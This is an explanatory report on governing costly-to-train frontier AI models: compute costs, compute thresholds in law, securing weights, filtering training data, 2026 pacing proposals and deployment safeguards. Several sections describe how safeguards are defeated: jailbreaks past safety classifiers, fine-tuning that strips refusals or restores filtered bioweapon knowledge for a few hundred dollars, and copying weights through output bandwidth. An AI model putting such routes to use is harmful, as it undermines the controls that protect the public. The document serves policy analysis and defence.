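# Overseeing AI models that are expensive to train but cheap to keep and run

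## What it costs to train, store and run a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, computer programs that take in text and produce more text. Most of the program is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model responds. A developer finds good values for the weights through training. The model guesses the next piece of a text, and the training software compares the guess with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. After trillions of guesses, and usually a further stage of practice on tasks, the developer saves the weights as a file. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. Models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and developers measure and price the use of their models by the token.

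Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, which means they keep the weights private and offer access through their own services, where they can watch for misuse and cut customers off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A recent example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

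Training a leading model takes at least hundreds of millions of dollars and one of a small number of very large data centres. The resulting file fits on a portable drive. If a model can help someone break into the control systems of a power grid or make a dangerous pathogen, governments and developers have to decide whether to put controls on training, which is rare and visible, on the file, or on everyday use.

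An AI model has four separate costs, which people tend to conflate. Training the model is mostly a one-time cost. Storing the file costs almost nothing. Keeping the model loaded in the memory of specialised chips costs money by the hour, even when nobody is using it. Using the model costs something for every token.

### Making the model

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, has the best-documented training cost of any leading model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in about September 2025 that the training run cost $490 million. Epoch multiplied the number of chip-hours, about 246 million on Nvidia's H100, by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. That many chip-hours is equivalent to about 114,000 chips running day and night for 90 days. A second method, which added the cost of electricity to the cost of the share of the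 chips' useful life that the run used up, gave the same answer. But both methods rely on the same estimate of the run's size, which is based largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as often vague.

Newer models have probably cost more to train, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. Seventeen months of growth at that rate would take Grok 4's $490 million to nearly $3 billion by December 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, and the most expensive run on the chart is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The chart may lag behind the trend because Epoch's database has cost estimates for only some models. Half a billion dollars is therefore a reasonable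 figure for a run with a published estimate, and one to three billion is a reasonable guess for the newest models.

The final training run is also only part of what a developer spends on computing before releasing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and about a tenth of that went on the final runs of the models it released. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest went on smaller experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models.

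Developing a model can cost less for a company that follows a rival, because it can learn which ideas worked, skip many of the experiments and pay for little more than the final training run. If that happens often, companies behind the frontier would be expected to spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

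### Storing the file and holding it in memory

Moonshot AI's page for its model *Kimi K3* gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes. That would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, so storing it would cost only the price of the drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over six hours. The actual download should be smaller, at roughly 1.4 terabytes, because Moonshot released the weights in a format that uses about four bits, or half a byte, per parameter.

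To answer at a useful speed, a stored model's weights have to be loaded into the fast memory attached to AI chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so 2.8 terabytes takes about 20 chips, and the four-bit version about 10. These are minimums, because the memory must also hold the model's working record of every conversation in progress, and spreading the model over more chips makes it faster. Moonshot recommends systems of 64 or more chips for running K3, according to the technology site i-SCOOP. Such systems are standard products. One rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, according to Epoch AI.

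Renting 20 chips around the clock would cost about $350,000 a year, and 64 chips about $1.1 million, at the $2 per chip per hour that Epoch used for the older H100. Newer chips rent for more, so these figures are rough and probably low, but they are still well under one per cent of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. The rental cost is the same whether the model answers one question a day or thousands an hour, and someone who needs the model only for a weekend can rent the chips for just that time.

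### Using it

Engineers measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

To process a token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training also works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training on a token therefore takes about six operations per parameter, about three times as many as generating a token, whatever the size of the model.

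Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so estimates of the computation they need should count only those active parameters. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 sub-networks, or "experts", in each of its expert layers and uses 16 of them for each token, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. Generating a token therefore takes about 208 billion FLOP, compared with 5.6 trillion if the model used all its parameters. The chips still have to hold the whole model in memory, because it may use different experts for the next token.

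Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. By the two rules, training takes as much compute as generating 45 trillion tokens with the finished model. Now suppose somebody gives the model a very long task of 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words. At 50 tokens a second, a single copy would need 23 days to finish it. The task would use about 1/450,000 of the training compute. If training cost $490 million and the chips worked as efficiently on the task as they did in training, the task would cost about $1,100.

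These figures, and the ones below, illustrate orders of magnitude, and a real system can differ from them by a factor of ten. They also describe the cost of one model at one moment, but Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

### What the training chips can do afterwards

When a training run ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the new model. Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calls the number of copies those chips can run at once a key parameter for governance, because it affects how large the model's impact can be on the day it is ready. A copy here means one stream of work. The streams share the weights in memory, so a thousand copies do not need a thousand sets of chips.

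If the run on 15 trillion tokens took 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips were doing the equivalent of generating 5.8 million tokens every second. Divide by 50 tokens a second for each copy, and the same chips at the same efficiency could run about 116,000 copies. In general:

copies ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)

The number of parameters cancels out because a bigger model needs more computation for each token but also needed more chips to train in the same time.

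Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a much higher number. In an essay of October 2024 Amodei wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could afterwards run "millions" of instances of it, and that this matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. The two figures differ because of what goes into them, and the sum is easy to move:

| Change to the assumptions | Copies at once |
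|---|---|
| None | 116,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training compute, in the same 90 days | 231,000 |
| Chips are half as efficient in generation as in training | 58,000 |
| Each copy reads eight tokens for every token it writes | 13,000 |
| Each copy writes 5 tokens a second instead of 50 | 1.2 million |

The factor of 6 covers learning from existing text but not reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning used to add little compute, but Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much on it as on the earlier stage when it made Grok 4. A run like that needs twice as many chips to finish in the same 90 days, and all of them are available afterwards.

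Lower efficiency has the opposite effect. Chips seldom reach their maximum speed, and they fall further short of it when they generate text. Denain and Wu assumed in their cost estimates that chips reach 15% to 35% of their maximum in ordinary training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generation. Their appendix gives a still lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. The main reason is that a chip has to fetch weights from memory for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI describes inference as frequently limited by memory bandwidth, the speed of that fetching, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Operators reduce the problem by handling many requests together, so that one fetch serves all of them.

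Long inputs add computation because the model has to process what it reads as well as what it writes. A programming agent may read thousands of lines of code to change ten. Epoch AI's estimates of serving capacity assume inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 tokens of output, and the table uses the low end. The table probably overstates how much output is lost to processing inputs, since an operator can save and reuse the results of earlier reading. But the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to those before it, which grows with the length of the text.

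Larger training runs explain Amodei's number better than slower copies do. Slowing the copies is the easiest way to reach a million in the table, but it cannot explain his number because he also expects them to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. With everything else unchanged, four times as much training text, together with an equal amount of reinforcement learning, would bring the count to about 926,000.

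A developer can also run a model on far more chips than it took to train it. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch's November 2026 figures. At a tenth of the chips' maximum speed, that is enough arithmetic to run about 14 million copies of a model with as few active parameters as Kimi K3, each writing 50 tokens a second. If each copy also reads eight tokens for every one it writes, the number falls to 1.6 million.

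"Millions" is therefore plausible for today's biggest sites, while 116,000 is closer to the number of copies that the chips from a more modest training run could support. An October 2026 report by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, estimates that the chip memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. However, Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computation for each task to perform at its best, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

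The same arithmetic applies to someone who has the model file but did not train the model. Sixty-four chips as fast as an H100, again running at a tenth of their maximum speed, could run about 600 copies of a model like Kimi K3 and would cost about $130 an hour to rent. That operation would be tiny compared with the developer's, but considerably larger than one person using a chatbot.

### Controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability

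Whether the high cost of training helps with control depends on what a policy targets. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between targeting the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and targeting a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. The fixed capability stays the same as the frontier advances.

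The high cost of making a frontier model helps regulators. It rises every year, few organisations can pay it, and the data centres are hard to hide. Toner gives the example of export controls on chips, which are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for reducing the number of players who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

Reaching a fixed level of capability for the first time may take the largest cluster in the world, but the cost of matching it then falls, and more developers can afford to do so. If the weights are stolen or the developer publishes them, anyone who obtains the file avoids the cost of training and pays only for storage, chips and the tokens they use. Toner places AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure among the threats that depend on a fixed level of capability. A model only has to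 be good enough for the attack, and it can be good enough long after it has stopped being the best.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would focus on training, the expensive step, by controlling who can train the most capable models and guarding the weights closely afterwards. Others would control use, through rules about who gets access, monitoring of what users do, and the power to withdraw the service. Toner thinks dangerous capabilities will spread eventually, and that society should use the time before they do, an "adaptation buffer", to build its defences. Still others expect running costs to become the main limit as developers get better results by using more compute on each answer, which would make a copy of the weights less useful to anyone without enough chips.

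## The case for controlling training and guarding the weights

Supporters of training controls want governments to act at the expensive stage, when they can still list the companies involved and inspect their data centres. If no model has a dangerous capability, nobody has to monitor or withdraw it later. If a developer does train a dangerous model, it alone holds the weights at first, and its own security can keep the model from everyone else.

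*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the national-security version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Much of the paper is about great powers, which the three writers expect to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are harder to deter, so for them the paper proposes nonproliferation, modelled on the controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from them. Its three pillars are compute security, information security and AI security.

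### Chips, weights and safeguards

Compute security means knowing where the advanced AI chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat them like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check these records on site, using tamper-evident cameras, and satellite images would reveal undeclared data centres. A chip can also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals between itself and known landmarks, and it could switch itself off in the wrong country. Changes to its firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could block connections to unapproved chips or let it run models but not train them.

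The authors focus on chips because they think compute largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that a group with few chips cannot train a leading model, but it has little bearing on a group that already has one. Sixty-four chips, enough to run a model like Kimi K3 well, amount to about 0.004% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A tracking system that lost track of one chip in ten thousand would lose more than 64 from this site alone. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the chip features would only reduce smuggling. That may be enough to stop anyone from secretly assembling a training cluster, but governments and developers also have to keep the weights out of reach to stop someone from running a stolen model.

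Information security, the second pillar, covers the weights and the research behind them. The authors want developers to be able to withstand well-funded terrorist groups and employees who would leak a model for ideological reasons, but they call security against a superpower implausible. Closing every route for espionage could take years and would mean removing many of the people who build the models, because at most US AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. The authors worry more about publication than about theft by a rival state, since terrorists can get published weights too and nobody can recall the weights once they are out. They suggest an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

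AI security consists of deployment-side controls on models that the public can use, such as filters for dangerous requests and identity checks on customers. These controls depend on the other two pillars, because someone who has the weights and the chips can run the model without these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues say the whole arrangement gives governments time to make society more resilient, and they do not present it as permanent. This fits the common argument that control over a fixed capability weakens over time.

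### Using training compute to pick out models

A rule about training has to apply before anyone can test the finished model, so legislators need something they can measure in advance. Several have chosen the number of FLOP used in training. A developer can calculate it from the model, at six FLOP for each parameter and token, or from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × maximum FLOP per second × share of the maximum achieved

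An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second. Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours to train. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, the training took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, though other reasonable assumptions could halve or double the figure. Outsiders can make the same rough estimate from the size of a data centre and the length of a run, so a regulator does not have to rely entirely on what the developer reports.

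*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. Compute rises with capability, developers can know it before they start training, and others can check it. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Testing a model's abilities is a more direct way to judge the danger, but it can't be done until training, the expensive step, is over.

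The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold than the American laws. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may pose "systemic risk" under the Act, and that its provider has to evaluate it. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. On the assumptions used above for Grok 4, and at $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million, so the Act covers models well below the frontier.

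American states have set the threshold ten times higher and added a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights.

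New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two tests and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

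Congress could still override these laws. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported in June on a bipartisan House proposal to do so. A 2023 federal executive order also used a 10^26 threshold, requiring developers to report on training runs above it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How well compute tracks danger

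Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main point is that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Better data and methods produce more capability per FLOP, as does distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B from the year before. By the six-FLOP rule, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as much.

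Developers could also exploit this deliberately. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines four ways to gain capability without a large new training run: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing one, enlarging one, and using more compute when running one. The last adds nothing to the compute total that the laws count.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these facts. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely, and would base the choice of safety measures on evaluations of the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against using it to settle high-stakes decisions. The case for keeping compute thresholds in law is mostly practical, since compute is easy to measure and picks out potentially dangerous models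 early.

Hooker's example is also compatible with the correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Their chart covers models trained with about 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. Across that thousandfold range, compute can predict performance well even when two similar models differ fivefold in training compute.

For a regulator trying to find the frontier, a fivefold error hardly matters, because the newest and largest runs will be far above the threshold. It matters much more for a regulator tracking a fixed capability, because as methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, and eventually a model with that ability falls below the threshold. The gap may already be large in the United States. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 16 trillion to reach 10^25.

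Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, along with many harmless ones. Under European law, the Commission can avoid this problem by designating a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, which should help keep them up to date if legislators act on its advice.

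### Protecting the file from thieves

Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They defined each level by the kind of attacker a developer at that level could probably stop, and roughly estimated the people and money such an attacker would have.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
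|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

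These budgets are small compared with the cost of training. The $1 million available to a criminal syndicate is about 0.2% of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, and the $10 million for an ordinary state operation is about 2%. Even the largest budget, $1 billion, is no more than a plausible guess at the cost of one of the newest runs. Theft is therefore by far the cheapest way to get a leading model that its developer has not published. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues described the attacks in terms of human labour. AI agents can now do some of that work, so each budget probably buys more today.

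Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published security standards that fit this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying its ASL-3 standard, which aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard does not cover states that target the company specifically, so it corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework refers to the RAND levels directly, recommending level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. A recommended level is a target, however, and outsiders have few ways to check whether a company has reached it.

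Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The work includes setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replacing outside software with the company's own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

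One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, because such a large file is then slow to copy. Anthropic introduced limits like this with ASL-3. Copying Kimi K3 takes about three hours at one gigabit a second but about 130 days at one megabit a second, and the slower connection could still carry all the text that 600 copies of the model write.

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights less well in a bigger service, which has to send out more text. The output of 116,000 copies would need nearly 200 megabits a second, and a thief using all of that capacity could copy the weights in about 17 hours. At that scale, the developer also needs monitoring that can distinguish ordinary answers from pieces of the weights.

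None of this helps when the developer chooses to publish the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. For an open-weight model, a training-side control has to be part of the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually make it safe by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals by fine-tuning it (training it a little more on examples they choose). A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the text before training, which leaves less for fine-tuning to recover.

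Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), from the open research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove information relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small language model to decide which of those to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

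The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing post-training methods.

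Filtering the training data remains effective after the weights are stolen or published. Monitoring, account bans and refusals all depend on the developer keeping control of the model or on users not modifying it. A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge wherever it runs, and anyone who wants it has to add it back.

Putting it back takes little computing, however. By the six-FLOP rule, the longest attack in the study used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take around ten hours on one H100 and cost about $20 at $2 an hour. For a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3, the same attack would cost around $300. Collecting the data is a greater obstacle, because 300 million tokens is roughly 225 million words of specialised text. O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks only up to that size, so a larger one might succeed.

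An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The researchers found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search tool retrieved it. Filtering therefore protects most when the information is hard to find, and less when a competent reader could assemble it from published papers. The models in the study were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed.

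Hacking is a harder case than biology because attacking computers takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Removing those skills would damage a model that companies want for writing software. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who finds a dangerous gap in the filter afterwards must either rely on weaker methods or pay to repeat much of the training.

### The 2026 proposals to slow training

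Several proposals in 2026 would control how fast companies develop more capable models. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down and were not asking anyone to do so yet.

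In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing more precisely, as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability come into existence in a country or in the world (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group thinks pacing could begin in the United States without an agreement with China, because if American companies went more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less worth stealing.

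By September, more people were asking for a slowdown. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. The same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from current models in an extra year or two. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

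At that stage Amodei's plan relied on evaluators inside the companies and on coordination between companies and between governments. Anthropic then began circulating a draft law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported in October that the draft would allow a ban on releasing or using a model only where there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

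Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, proposing a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Constantin reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies could block training as well as deployment if a model reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

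The power to block training would be harder to apply than the power in the October draft. Officials can justify stopping a release with tests on the finished model, but to stop a training run they would have to rely on a forecast or on tests of a partly trained model. They would have to act on this weaker evidence to stop a dangerous model before its weights exist.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training before using it to improve later models. Without this rule, the developer could immediately use its training chips to run many copies of the model to work on its successor. The wait would give people time to study the model first. Customers and outside regulators would not see a breach inside the company, so enforcement would depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

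Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. This and the six-week delay to its next model are both modest steps. According to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes, the company has continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, and Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that a big laboratory with a single family of models could absorb, and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

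How far this is true depends on whom a law covers. California's law already exempts developers below a revenue threshold from its heaviest duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a provider's obligations only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a federal law copied both rules, most of the custom models Sacks has in mind would be exempt. But VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise. The same exemptions would leave many of those models unregulated.

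Other critics doubt that AI companies should set the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal rules should set a minimum and let states go further.

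Competition with China is the main strategic objection to slowing down. Amodei estimates in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead if it delayed the next American model by the full 90 days. The real delay should be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research. The US would also regain some of the lost lead if Lifland and colleagues are right that Chinese developers depend on American models. Neither effect has a good estimate, so it is unclear how much of its lead the US would lose.

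Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement. Even a strict law would apply to future models and leave existing weights in place.

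## The case for controlling use

A model causes harm only when someone runs it and acts on what it produces, so supporters of deployment-side controls want to intervene at that point. As long as the developer keeps the weights to itself, it can screen and monitor users, strengthen safeguards that turn out to be weak and, as a last resort, switch the model off.

Controls on use can also be based on better evidence than controls on training. Testers can examine the finished model instead of guessing what it can do from its FLOP count, and the developer can see what people do with it. Rules on use can also be narrower. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may want a model to look for the same flaw in the same software, and a limit on training can't deny the model to the gang without also denying it to the hospital.

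### How the safeguards depend on each other

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a well-documented example of combining these controls. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

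Much of the protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Many security tasks are ambiguous because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak, which is a way of getting past the classifiers, may give access only to material in this margin. More serious jailbreaks unlock one dangerous behaviour, and the worst, called universal jailbreaks, unlock a whole class of them.

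This caution causes false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly a thousand false alarms for each harmful request caught. These rates are invented, but the result is similar for any rare kind of misuse. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by passing blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

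Even a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying, so it needs to be combined with account bans. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Banning the account after three blocked requests would cut that to about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent: people learn from failures and developers fix weaknesses.

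A count of blocked requests would be a poor basis for a ban, though. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a lawful programmer would reach three blocked requests after about 300 requests on average. The developer has to look at the pattern of a customer's requests over time, which means keeping records. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days for this kind of work, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy creates real difficulties with customers.

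Bans depend on identity checks, because a banned user could otherwise open another account and try again. OpenAI vets applicants before giving them access to its most sensitive security models. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has several tiers and that government agencies go through the same vetting as commercial customers.

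Staged release uses the same vetting to decide who gets a new model first. In April, Anthropic restricted an earlier version of Mythos to a small group of defenders. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through its invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A small group is easier to monitor than the public, but its members have to protect their own accounts. A thief who stole one firm's login could use the model until somebody noticed, but would not have the weights.

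Withdrawal requires no judgement about individual users. The developer stops running the model for customers, and lawful users lose it along with everyone else.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours the company switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

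The letter gave no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, which David Sacks gave in public. By this account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

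The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood what the jailbreak could do. The company said the jailbreak exposed a small number of minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It wanted the government to be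 able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

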